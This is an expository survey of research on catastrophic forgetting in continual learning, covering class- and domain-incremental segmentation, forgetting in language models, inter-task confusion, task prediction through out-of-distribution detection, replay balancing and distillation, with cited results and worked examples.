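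Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, taught a network 15 classes of objects and then five more. The early layers stayed very stable, and most of the change occurred in later layers, especially in the decoder, which turns features into a map of labels. For one network with protected weights, they built a hybrid from its layers before and after it learned the new classes. The hybrid still labelled people correctly when its first 17 layers came from the later version, but labelled them "background" when the 18th did too.

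The network learns to classify objects from old classes as background because they can appear in new training images, where the labels mark them as background. The presence of these old objects also appears to preserve features. When Kalb and Beyerer removed images containing them from the second task, the middle layers changed more.

They also froze the encoder (the layers before the decoder) and retrained the decoder on all classes. They measured mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by the area the two cover together, then averages over classes. After plain sequential training, retraining the decoder raised this score from 9.0% to 27.9%, closing about two fifths of the gap to the 54.6% reached by a network trained on all classes together. The encoder had either lost the features needed to close the rest of the gap or never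 learned them. Buses and trains, which came in different tasks, remained hard to tell apart.

*Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Kalb and Beyerer, 2023) reports the opposite effect for new weather. A network learned to segment street scenes in clear weather and was then trained on scenes with night, rain, fog or snow, using the same 19 classes. Its score on clear scenes, initially 72.0%, fell by 26 to 33 points. The layers nearest the input changed most, particularly for fog and snow.

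Much of the trouble came from batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its average and spread. At test time the network uses running averages from training, which reflect rainy images after training on rain. Kalb and Beyerer recomputed them on a mixture of clear and rainy scenes without changing any weights, and the score on clear scenes rose from 38.8% to 58.2%. After training on fog, the gain was only about 6 points.

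Measured with a probe at the end of the network, such damage could look like feature forgetting, even though a few outdated averages near the input cause it. Accuracy loss that is easy to repair does not always come from the output layer. This repair used old images, as a probe does.

The two studies used different networks, datasets and learning rates, so they can't prove that the setting alone determines which layers change. But the contrast is plausible, because fog changes how edges and colours look, while a sheep has much the same edges and colours as a cow and mainly needs a new label. In class-incremental learning, the push on old classes still affects the features. According to Masip and colleagues, the strength of this effect depends on how strongly features respond together on the new data and how closely they align with the old classes' output weights.

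### Pretrained vision networks

Pretraining on a large collection of images kept feature forgetting negligible in the experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, but its effects on new domains were more mixed in the weather experiments. A self-supervised form of pretraining called DINO reduced forgetting after rain from 33.2 to 23.4 points, while another, SwAV, increased forgetting after fog from 28.0 to 32.8. Randomly changing colour and brightness while the network learned clear scenes helped more, and combining this with DINO reduced forgetting after rain to 8.2 points. These changes probably make the first layers rely less on colour, so those layers need less adjustment when the weather changes.

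There is also evidence that features for old classes degrade during class-incremental learning. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Model-Based Class-Incremental Learning through Neural Collapse* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on a sequence of new classes and reported that the old classes became less linearly separable. It attributes forgetting mainly to this drop in separability. However, its evidence is a measure of how evenly the class means are spaced, which doesn't show how much accuracy a probe would lose. The result may also depend on which small set of weights the method fine-tunes.

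A network's features can stay stable because it learns little from new classes. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, trained networks on 500 classes of ImageNet and then on five further groups of 100, storing 20 images per old class. At each stage they froze the features and retrained the output layer on all 1,000 classes. With plain replay and with iCaRL, accuracy fell after the first stage. With five other methods it hardly changed, which means that the features were no better after 1,000 classes than after 500. The networks trained with those five methods had avoided feature forgetting by learning almost nothing new. Accuracy rose steadily when the network learned all the classes of each stage together, and it also rose with methods such as DER, which add a new feature extractor at each stage.

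### Language models

Zheng, Qiu and Ma (2023) found a particularly wide gap between the output layer's accuracy and what the features still supported in *Learn or Recall?*. They trained language models to recognise what users of a digital assistant want, in 15 tasks that each added new kinds of request. Accuracy fell from about 98% to 10% by the end, while the accuracy of a linear probe barely fell after the second task. The output weights of old classes had moved away from their original position relative to the features, but they were no shorter than those of new classes.

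Pretraining does not explain all of this, because even a model with random starting weights had high probe accuracy on the same requests after sequential training. The task is apparently simple enough for almost any transformer's features. Pretraining made a considerable difference on a harder task, identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related.

Language models also allow a comparison similar to that between new classes and new domains. Predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is classification, with one class per token. Text in a new language contains many tokens that were previously rare and omits many that were common. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several models further on Korean text and measured how much worse they became on old material such as English and code. Freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients, which mostly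 belong to tokens rare or absent in the Korean text, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five of their six settings. The models still learned Korean just as well as without freezing. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference.

English instructions, which use familiar tokens, gave a different result. In the two models with separate input and output weights, freezing the whole output layer removed less than 3% of the forgetting, whereas freezing certain middle layers removed 28% and 40%. With Korean instructions, freezing the whole output layer did not help those two models, but slowing updates to the output weights with the smallest gradients removed about 30% of the forgetting.

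The reason is again the downward push on the scores of absent classes. The Adam optimiser keeps this push from fading because it divides each average gradient by that gradient's typical size. A tiny gradient that always has the same sign therefore produces almost as large a step as a big one, and the output weights of absent tokens keep drifting.

This was hard to reverse. Han and colleagues tried subtracting the drift shared by the absent tokens, but recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting. Other changes in the same output weights had partly compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone helped little. This edit is much cruder than retraining the layer on old data, but the result shows that a fault in the output layer may be hard to correct even when its location is known.

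*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines how long features survive in a small model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model stopped producing French well before 100 steps of English-only training, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after that. If French returned to the training data early, the model recovered it at once, but later it had to relearn French much more slowly.

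Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why. The model soon stopped using grammar rules that were missing from the new data, but could interpret them for far longer. A steady gradient moves a weight by an amount proportional to $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random fluctuations between batches move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Moving a weight a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$ with a steady gradient and $1/\eta^2$ with fluctuations. If steady gradients change the outputs and fluctuations change the representations, then at a third of the learning rate, outputs should change three times more slowly and representations nine times. Luo and colleagues found both patterns. Weight decay could speed up the slower process, with representations disappearing after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, the same timescale on which old class means shrink in the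 theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues.

In larger language models that write code, the separation appeared only in some cases. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports another example of how much a model can retain. A pretrained model that controls a robot from images and instructions regained its best performance on old tasks in under 10% of the original training steps, while a model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time.

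## Telling apart classes that were never trained together

A network can also confuse two classes because it never learned how they differ. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give an example in which the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs. The network needs only colour for either task, so it may never learn a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. If it doesn't, white cats and white dogs have the same features and get the same scores, and no change to the output layer can separate them.

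Masana and colleagues call this problem inter-task confusion. An offset can correct task-recency bias but not inter-task confusion, because it can't create a missing feature. In *Resolving Task Confusion in Dynamic Expansion Architectures for Class Incremental Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found both problems in networks that expand with each task. They call the preference for new classes "old-new confusion".

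### When one offset is enough

Suppose one classifier always tells cats from dogs, another always tells cows from horses, and we combine them by picking the highest of the four scores. For an image $x$, let $m(x)$ be the highest new-class score minus the highest old-class score. If we add an offset $c$ to both old scores, the answer for a cat or dog is right when $c > m(x)$, and the answer for a cow or horse is right when $c < m(x)$. One offset therefore makes every answer right exactly when

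$$\max_{x \text{ old}} m(x) \;<\; c \;<\; \min_{x \text{ new}} m(x)$$

If $m(x)$ ranges from 1 to 3 on cats and dogs and from 5 to 8 on cows and horses, any offset between 3 and 5 separates the two groups. If $m(x)$ reaches 6 on some cats, no offset separates them completely.

Lesort and colleagues give a small example with four images, two features and no output biases. The network learns classes 0 and 1 first, then learns classes 2 and 3 while the old output weights stay unchanged.

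| True class | Features | Scores for 0 and 1 | Scores for 2 and 3 | $m(x)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 1, −1 | 1, 4 | 3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1, 1 | 3, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, −2) | 0, 0 | −4, −6 | −4 |
| 3 | (−3, −2) | 3, −3 | −7, −3 | −6 |

The network ranks the classes correctly within each task but gets all four images wrong when it compares classes across tasks. No single offset can correct these errors, because it would have to be above 3 for the old images and below −6 for the new ones.

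Yet the network could get all four answers right with these same features. The second feature is positive for old images and negative for new ones, so adding ten times its value to both old scores would be enough. Training on one task at a time provides no signal for learning this correction. Inter-task confusion can therefore come from the output layer as well as from missing features.

Lesort and colleagues use the example of cats and cows to argue against relying only on protecting old weights. While the network learns cats, the output weights for "cow" don't exist yet, and by the time it learns cows, the cat images are gone. Training therefore never compares the "cat" and "cow" scores for a cat image. Nothing guarantees that the "cat" score will be higher, although it may be, by luck or because the classes look very different.

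### The comparisons that training leaves out

Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, break a classifier's loss into one part for each pair of classes. If one task contains cats and dogs and another contains cows and horses, only two of the six pairs fall within a task. When CIFAR-100 is divided into ten tasks of ten classes, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs are split between tasks. In their model, sequential training minimises only the within-task parts. They therefore object to calling the resulting errors forgetting, because the network never learned to tell those classes apart.

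According to their "Infeasibility Theorem", even a network with the lowest possible total loss on the within-task pairs is not optimal over all pairs. The theorem assumes that different weights minimise the within-task loss and the loss over all pairs, which is most of its conclusion. Their model also leaves out part of ordinary training. When the loss covers all four classes, training on a cow does compare "cow" with "cat", but only on images of cows. This causes task-recency bias, which making the same comparison on images of cats would have counteracted. Task-recency bias and the difficulty of telling apart classes that were never trained together therefore both arise from the absence of old images.

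*CroMo-Mixup* (2024) describes an experiment that removes forgetting but keeps the tasks separate. The network learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and repeatedly returned to each one, so no task was absent for long. Classes from different tasks still overlapped under contrastive self-supervised learning, which learns features without labels by comparing images. For supervised learning, however, *CroMo-Mixup* attributes such overlap to forgetting. A likely reason for the difference is that labels let a supervised network compare cats with cows even in separate batches, because each class is the right answer for some images and a wrong answer for others.

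Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, measured how much the missing features cost. They trained one network on CIFAR-100 with a loss over all classes. For another, they applied softmax within each task separately, so training never rewarded features that separate classes of different tasks. They then froze the features of both and retrained the output layers on stored images, with equal numbers per class to reduce task-recency bias. Final accuracies in percent were:

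| Stored images per class | 10 tasks, loss over all classes | 10 tasks, loss within tasks | 20 tasks, loss over all classes | 20 tasks, loss within tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| All | 66.8 | 56.6 | 67.0 | 51.8 |

With every image available, features that separate tasks added about 10 points for ten tasks and 15 for twenty. Replay with 20 images per class gave roughly half of that benefit. But using all the images instead of 20 per class added 22 points even for the network with the within-task loss. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that missing cross-task features are not the main cause of the gap, and suspect that the tasks help one another too little. Inter-task confusion could still account for some of those 22 points, because the output layer also had only 20 images per class for learning to compare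 classes from different tasks.

They also propose a different measure of forgetting. After each task, they tested the network on the classes of the first $k$ tasks and let it choose only among those classes. With ten tasks and 20 images per class, this accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points from its peak, while the usual measure gave 28.8 points of forgetting. Most of the usual figure therefore reflects competition from newer classes. The new measure doesn't show whether the network wrongly picks newer classes because of biased scores or poor comparisons, since it excludes those classes from the possible answers.

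### The probability of the task and the probability of the class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, separate these errors with probabilities. They assume that no image belongs to two tasks, or to two classes within a task. An image is then a cat exactly when it belongs to the first task and, among that task's classes, is a cat. The probability of a class is therefore, as before, the probability $p(k \mid x)$ of its task $k$ times its probability within that task. Taking minus the logarithm for the correct class turns the product into a sum:

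$$L_{\text{class}} = L_{\text{within}} + L_{\text{task}}$$

For the image of a 0 with scores 3, 1 and 4, where 2 is the new class, the within-task probability is 88% and the task probability is 29.5%. The corresponding losses are 0.13 and 1.22, which add up to the 1.35 calculated earlier, so nine tenths of the loss comes from choosing the wrong task.

The paper's bounds follow directly. If the within-task loss is at most $\epsilon$ and the task loss is at most $\delta$, the total is at most $\epsilon + \delta$. Neither loss can be negative, so if the total is at most $\eta$, each loss is too. Good class-incremental predictions therefore require a good choice of both the task and the class within it, however the network was trained.

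### Recognising unfamiliar images

If a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, a cow is unlike anything in its training data. If that classifier could flag the cow as unfamiliar while the cow-and-horse classifier flagged it as familiar, their outputs would identify the task. Recognising unfamiliar inputs in this way is called out-of-distribution detection.

Let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that the detector for task $k$ gives to $x$ belonging to its task. To turn the separate detectors into a choice of task, Kim and colleagues divide each output by the total:

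$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{q_k(x)}{\sum_i q_i(x)}$$

If the loss of each detector is at most $\delta_k$, they prove that for an image from task $t$

$$L_{\text{task}} \le e^{\delta_t} \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\delta_k}\right)$$

This goes to zero as the detectors become perfect. Conversely, the task probabilities can serve as detectors, with a loss no greater than $L_{\text{task}}$. In this sense, identifying the task and detecting unfamiliar images are the same problem.

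The sum also shows why having many tasks makes the problem harder. Suppose each of ten detectors assigns 90% probability to the right answer. The detector for the true task outputs 0.9 and the other nine output 0.1 each, so the true task gets a probability of only $0.9/(0.9 + 9 \times 0.1) = 50\%$. The general bound guarantees only about 33%.

To test the theory, Kim and colleagues used two methods that protect old tasks almost completely. HAT learns which units matter to each task and blocks later changes to them. SupSup finds a separate sub-network for each task. Both have separate outputs for each task, and at test time they predict the class with the highest score across all tasks. Kim and colleagues then replaced the training within each task with CSI, a detection method that, among other things, treats rotated images as unfamiliar. For comparison, they included DER++, a form of dark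 experience replay and the strongest replay method on this test.

The table shows results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. The last column is class-incremental accuracy divided by within-task accuracy. This ratio is how often the network picks the right task for images it classifies correctly within their task.

| Method | Within-task accuracy | Class-incremental accuracy | Right task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
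| HAT | 84.0% | 41.1% | 49% |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0% | 63.3% | 69% |
| SupSup | 87.9% | 44.6% | 51% |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0% | 65.1% | 70% |
| DER++ | 84.0% | 53.7% | 64% |

CSI also improved the choice of class within each task, but that explains little of the gain. If HAT had still picked the right task only 49% of the time, its accuracy would have risen to about 45% rather than 63.3%. The methods with CSI beat DER++ without storing any images.

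Kim and colleagues also used 2,000 stored images to rescale and shift the scores of each task. This raised both HAT with CSI and SupSup with CSI to 65.2%. Across all six benchmarks, the correction added at most 6 points. For networks that learn each task separately, better features for recognising a task's images therefore mattered more than adjusting the scores afterwards.

Learning without forgetting showed the opposite problem. Kim and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a task's detector gives a higher score to a random image from its own task than to one from another task. Adding an offset to a detector's scores doesn't change its AUC, because both scores shift equally. Learning without forgetting had the highest AUC of nine methods, 88.3%, but an accuracy of only 45.3%. Its scores could be used to distinguish each task's images from those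 of other tasks, but they weren't comparable between tasks.

A simpler detection method, ODIN, then raised its accuracy to 51.8%, although the AUC fell slightly. For most other methods, accuracy and AUC rose or fell together. ODIN divides the scores by a temperature, applies softmax within each task and slightly alters the image. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to the temperature, which they say acts like a correction for the bias towards later tasks. Softmax within each task probably helps too, since it cancels any constant added to all of a task's scores.

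### Comparing a task with the other tasks

A general detector has to be ready for any unfamiliar image. A class-incremental network needs to rule out only the other tasks it has learned, and stored images show what those look like. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, use this information. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, the best test of whether $x$ comes from task $t$ or from the others uses the ratio

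$$\frac{p_t(x)}{p_{\text{others}}(x)}$$

where $p_t$ and $p_{\text{others}}$ describe how common such an image is in task $t$ and in the other tasks.

In their example, a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in task $t$, and mean 0 and variance 0.01 in the other tasks. The value 0 is more typical of task $t$ than 1 is, but it is ten times as common in the other tasks as in task $t$. The value 1 almost never occurs in the other tasks, so it is much stronger evidence for task $t$. A detector that uses only $p_t$ would wrongly rank 0 above 1.

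Real images have too many dimensions for this calculation, so the method works with distances between features. An image gets a high score for a task if it is close to one of that task's class means and far from the nearest stored images of other tasks. Lin, Shao and colleagues combine this score with the task's highest class score and turn the results into task probabilities with softmax. They use HAT to protect old tasks and train with an added "other" class, whose examples are stored images from earlier tasks.

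With a pretrained network, HAT alone averaged 63.4% accuracy over five benchmarks. Adding the likelihood ratio raised this to 71.3%, adding the highest class score raised it to 68.7%, and adding both raised it to 76.2%. Joint training reached 81.3%. The pretraining data did not include 389 ImageNet classes similar to those in the benchmarks, to keep the test fair. Halving the number of stored images lowered the combined method's average only to 75.6%. Even a few stored images seem to provide much of the missing comparison between classes that were never trained together, although some of the benefit may come from the "other" class in training.

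### What it takes for class-incremental learning to be possible

In *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning*, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) ask whether class-incremental learning can succeed without full access to old data. They call it learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available classifier as the number of examples grows. They first prove that learning each task well on its own isn't enough. A classifier can perfectly separate cats from dogs and cows from horses but still fail when it has to choose among all four, as in the four-image example.

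They then prove that class-incremental learning is possible if the network can learn each task together with a detector for unfamiliar images. The proof requires several assumptions:

- The network forgets nothing about old tasks.
- No image belongs to more than one task, and the boundaries between tasks are clear.
- Detection is itself learnable, which earlier work proved only under certain conditions.
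- The network has enough capacity to classify and detect without error.
- The loss over all tasks is no greater than a sum of losses on the individual tasks.

When tasks have equal weight, the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The theorem doesn't specify how many images a network would need. Much of the difficulty also lies in meeting the assumption about detection, because a detector for the first task must reject cows before it has been trained on any. The detector can't do that if white cats and white dogs have identical features.

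### New domains and protected weights

In domain-incremental learning, the same answer can be right in every task, so its probability is a sum over tasks:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, k)$$

Suppose a network in domain-incremental learning can't distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs and gives each domain a probability of 50%. If it gives "cat" a probability of 90% for an indoor photograph and 80% for an outdoor one, the overall probability of "cat" is 85%. In class-incremental learning, only one task contains cats. If the network gives that task a probability of 50%, "cat" can get at most 50%, however well the network distinguishes cats from dogs. Identifying the domain can still help when the same features call for different answers in different domains, but it isn't necessary when the answers agree.

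Protecting old weights can preserve $p(y \mid x, k)$ but gives no training signal for $p(k \mid x)$. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore suspect that learning new classes requires either replay, which lets the network compare classes from different tasks during training, or a separate template or model for each class, which lets it compare them at test time.

Elastic weight consolidation's accuracy of about 20% on Split MNIST is weak evidence for this hypothesis, because extreme task-recency bias would produce the same accuracy. HAT also protects old tasks, but it learns each task's outputs separately, so training on new digits doesn't lower the scores of old ones. In tests by Kim and colleagues, HAT reached 81.9% on Split MNIST without stored images. The two methods were tested on different networks, but the result suggests that much of the failure on digits comes from biased scores rather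 than an inability to compare classes from different tasks. On CIFAR-100, HAT's accuracy fell from 84.0% within tasks to 41.1% across all classes, which fits the hypothesis better.

### One visual style for each task

If identifying the task is the main difficulty, making tasks look different should help. Chen and Zhou tested this in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*. They divided CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five further tasks of ten each. In one version, all images kept their original look, while in the other, a style-transfer network redrew the images of each later task in its own style, such as brush strokes or candy. Test images had the same style as their task's training images, so style alone could reveal the task.

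The table compares the version with the original look, listed first, to the version with separate styles. Within-task accuracy is measured on the first task, whose test images were the same in both versions.

| Method | Forgetting (points) | Right task (%) | First-task accuracy within task (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iCaRL | 59.4 → 26.0 | 50.1 → 84.3 | 36.2 → 79.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 49.4 → 23.5 | 49.0 → 85.4 | 42.1 → 83.8 |
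| DER (a new extractor per task) | 40.3 → 0.5 | 82.7 → 98.7 | 35.1 → 96.8 |
| L2P | 4.4 → 13.5 | 92.7 → 81.3 | 90.5 → 83.7 |

Two other methods also forgot less with separate styles, and all six methods forgot less on DomainNet, where each task had its own real domain. Some of the reduction in forgetting may be misleading, because the redrawn images were harder to learn and the network had less accuracy to lose on them. The first task doesn't have this problem, and networks forgot less of it too. Average accuracy over the sequence rose from 58.9% to 61.2% for iCaRL, but fell from 50.5% to 48.0% for learning without forgetting.

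The styles clearly helped most networks identify the task, but that can't explain everything, because within-task accuracy, which assumes that the task is known, more than doubled for iCaRL. Chen and Zhou therefore conclude that the networks also retained more of what they had learned. They found that when the styles differed, the sets of weights that consecutive tasks changed were less similar. This fits the gradient formula for the output layer, in which training on a cow changes the scores of a cat less when their features have less in common.

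DER's 35.1% within-task accuracy in the original version is harder to explain. Its old feature extractors stay frozen, so lost features are an unlikely cause, and changes in the output layer seem more likely. L2P does worse with separate styles, probably because it keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains only a small set of shared inputs, which have to change for every new style.

A more decisive test would mix up the styles at test time, for example by showing cats in the style of the cow task. If the network then classified them as cows, it would be relying on style to choose the task. Chen and Zhou point out that the original trick has little practical use, since one must know an image's task to give it the right style. They instead pushed the features of different tasks apart during training, without altering the images. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, this reduced iCaRL's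 forgetting from 51.3 to 34.0 points and raised its average accuracy from 64.2% to 70.1%. On photographs of 200 bird species, where the tasks look much more alike, forgetting fell by less than 6 points and accuracy barely changed.

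## Changing the loss and the replayed data

Training on an image of a new class lowers the scores of old classes, and only images of those old classes raise them again. Researchers have tried stopping new images from lowering the old scores, showing the network old classes more often, and penalising it when its outputs move away from its earlier outputs.

### Leaving old classes out of the loss

The simplest change is to apply softmax only to a set $C$ of current classes:

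$$L = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{z_j}}$$

In the labels trick, as *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* defines it, $C$ contains the classes in the current batch. Masana and colleagues use the classes of the current task, which is nearly the same when there are no stored images. A class outside $C$ does not appear in the loss, so the gradient for its score is zero. (The Temporal-Adjusted Loss of Ma and Zhu weakens the push on such classes instead of removing it.)

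When no images are stored, this loss works better than the full one. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Masana and colleagues measured a gain of 3.1 points after three tasks and the 2.2-point gain described earlier after all ten, when accuracy was 10.1%. They also found that keeping the old output weights fixed helped more than storing a few images per class.

Still, 10.1% is about what a network would get by recognising only the last ten classes. The same network reached 38.3% when given the task of each test example. The restricted loss never compares classes from different tasks, so adding 100 to the scores of "cow" and "horse" would not change it, although the network would then classify every cat as a cow or a horse. The features had also degraded, since learning without forgetting reached 76.6% on the same test with the task known.

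### Different losses for new and stored images

With stored images, the loss can treat old and new data differently. SS-IL (separated softmax for incremental learning) uses one softmax for the old classes and another for the new ones:

$$L = \begin{cases} -\log \dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in \text{new}} e^{z_j}} & \text{for a new image} \\[2ex] -\log \dfrac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j \in \text{old}} e^{z_j}} & \text{for an image of an old class} \end{cases}$$

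ER-ACE (experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy) uses the same loss for new images, but its softmax for stored images covers all classes seen so far. The table gives the gradients for the scores of cat, dog, cow and horse, in that order, when all four scores are equal. A positive gradient means training lowers the score.

| Loss | New image of a cow | Stored image of a cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
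| Full | 0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| SS-IL | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| ER-ACE | 0, 0, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

Under SS-IL, the changes to the output biases add up to zero within the old classes and within the new classes, so the average bias of one group can't drift away from that of the other. If the two groups start level, they stay roughly level. The network doesn't learn this balance from the data, because no image trains it to rank a class in one group above a class in the other, such as "cat" above "cow". SS-IL also keeps a copy of the old network and matches its outputs, which takes extra memory and computation.

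ER-ACE compares old and new classes only on stored images, which can create the opposite bias, toward old classes. In a batch with one new cow, one new horse, one stored cat and one stored dog, the gradients of the full loss cancel if all four classes have equal scores. With ER-ACE, they average −0.125 for each old class and +0.125 for each new one, so training lowers the new classes' scores.

The remedy is to store images of the new classes too. When training makes a single pass over the data, this usually happens automatically, because the store takes in images of the current task as they arrive. Mittal, Galesso and Brox (2021), in *Essentials for Class Incremental Learning*, build a small set before each task with equally many images of every class, old and new, and apply the full softmax only to that set. For the rest of the new data, they use a softmax over the new classes only. They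 found that separating the softmaxes didn't remove the bias completely, so they also lowered the learning rate after the first task.

These changes help little in domain-incremental learning, because every task contains the same classes and there are no old classes to leave out of the loss.

### Balanced batches and balanced fine-tuning

Balanced sampling makes all classes equally common in training without changing the loss. This removes the bias towards new classes, at least on the training images.

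Balancing the classes takes more training, in addition to the risk of memorising the stored images. In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, with 20 stored images per class, an ordinary pass over the data uses 6,800 images, while a balanced pass that includes every new image uses 50,000, counting repeats. Training can stop sooner, but then the network sees fewer of the new images.

In balanced fine-tuning, the network first trains on all the available data for a task, then briefly on equal numbers of images from every class. End-to-End Incremental Learning (EEIL), which introduced this second stage, also penalizes changes to the outputs for the new classes, because most of their images are left out of the stage and the network could otherwise forget those classes. With five tasks of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images, Masana and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47.6% for EEIL and 40.9% for plain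 replay. EEIL was the most accurate of the six methods in that test, although it still showed some task-recency bias.

How well balancing works depends heavily on the size of the store. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* tests several additions to replay on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks of five classes, with a single pass over the data. "Balanced review" is a final stage of training on a balanced part of the store. The table gives final accuracy in percent:

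| Addition to replay | 1,000 stored images | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.1 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Labels trick | 17.0 | 21.2 | 22.5 |
| Separate softmaxes | 16.9 | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Balanced review | 14.6 | 31.2 | 36.8 |

The labels trick helped most with the smallest store and hardly at all with the larger ones. On CORe50, a collection of 50 household objects, it lowered accuracy at all three sizes, by up to 3.3 points. The comparisons it removes are probably worth keeping when many images are stored. Balanced review helped least with the smallest store, adding 3.5 points, and most with the largest, adding 15. This fits the worry about memorisation, since the smallest store's 1,000 images are only ten per class. Part of the gain may come from extra training rather than balance, because the network is still undertrained after a single pass.

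The paper's own contribution is a different optimiser, natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly that step changes the network's predictions. With 10,000 stored images, it raised accuracy from 21.8% to 23.9% for plain replay. It also added to the gains from the other two methods, raising accuracy from 25.5% to 33.0% with separate softmaxes and from 36.8% to 39.9% with balanced review.

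The choice of images to store also matters. Masana and colleagues found that keeping difficult images near the boundary between classes works badly over long sequences. After ten tasks with 2,000 stored images, plain replay reached 37.1% with randomly chosen images and 20.4% with those nearest the boundary. Choosing images whose average features are close to the class average gave 36.5%. For EEIL, that method did slightly better than random choice, at 42.1% against 40.8%.

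### Distillation

Distillation uses the network from before the current task as a teacher. For each image, it penalises the new network for changing the probabilities that the old one assigned to the old classes:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_{k \in \text{old}} \hat{p}_k \log p_k$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ comes from the old network and $p_k$ from the new one. Both are softmax probabilities over the old classes only, with the scores first divided by a temperature $T$. Learning without Forgetting applies this loss to the new images, and methods that store images usually apply it to the stored ones too. Wu and colleagues gave it a weight of $n/(n+m)$ for $n$ old and $m$ new classes, so its weight is 0.8 with 80 old classes and 20 new ones.

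The gradient for the score of an old class is $(p_k - \hat{p}_k)/T$, and for a new class it is zero. The gradients for the old classes add up to zero, so distillation preserves the differences between old scores but not their level. Suppose the old network gave a cat image scores of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". If the new network gives it 1 and −1, the probabilities computed over the old classes are still 88% and 12%, and the distillation loss is at its minimum. But if the new class "cow" scores 2, the network predicts "cow".

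*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) reports that a network trained with cross-entropy alone assigned 4,027 images of old classes to new classes. Adding distillation raised the number to 4,314, although the network confused old classes with one another less often.

Distillation still helps when there are no stored images. In the ten-task test by Masana and colleagues, it raised final accuracy from 10.1% to 30.2% and within-task accuracy from 38.3% to 76.6%. With 2,000 stored images, it lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 30.8%. The stored images already protect the old classes to some extent, so the distillation penalty may mainly hinder learning new ones. Distillation also requires a second copy of the network and an extra prediction for every training image.

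### When strict matching causes bias

Gao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining Fairness in Logit-based Knowledge Distillation for Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that distillation can itself cause task-recency bias. An old network that was never trained on cows may classify a cow as a cat with high confidence. Distillation then trains the new network to preserve the wide gap between the scores for "cat" and the other old classes on that image, while cross-entropy trains it to score "cow" highest. In their experiment, the old network gave more than 90% probability to a single old class on 35.6% of the new images.

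Suppose "cat" scores 5 points above "dog" on the cow image. If distillation keeps that gap, "cow" must score more than 5 points above "dog" for the network to classify the image correctly. The network can achieve this by raising the "cow" score on all images, including those of cats and dogs. Gao and colleagues don't trace this step in detail, but it plausibly explains how the conflict leads to the bias.

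The first attempt included the new classes in the new network's softmax during distillation. This nearly eliminated forgetting of the first task, but accuracy on the second task stayed at zero. The old network's probabilities add up to 1 over the old classes, even for an image of a new class such as cow, so a new network that matches them perfectly gives the new classes zero probability.

To fix this, they normalise the scores before comparing them. For each image, they subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation, calculating both over the old classes for the old network and over all classes for the new one. The scores 2, 4 and 6 then become −1, 0 and 1, as do 1, 2 and 3. The new network can therefore shrink or stretch its scores without penalty as long as their relative spacing stays the same. A second loss does the same for each old class across the images in a batch, so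 the new network also preserves which images look most like a cat.

The paper's formula and pseudocode for the distillation loss differ. In the formula, the new network's softmax covers all classes, but in the pseudocode it covers only the old ones. The formula would therefore penalise any probability given to a new class. The pseudocode is probably the intended version, because the paper's worked example has three old classes and a distillation loss near zero even though the network correctly picks a new class. That is impossible under the formula, because if a new class has the highest probability, the three old ones have at most three quarters of the total, which makes the loss at least 0.29 at a temperature of 1.

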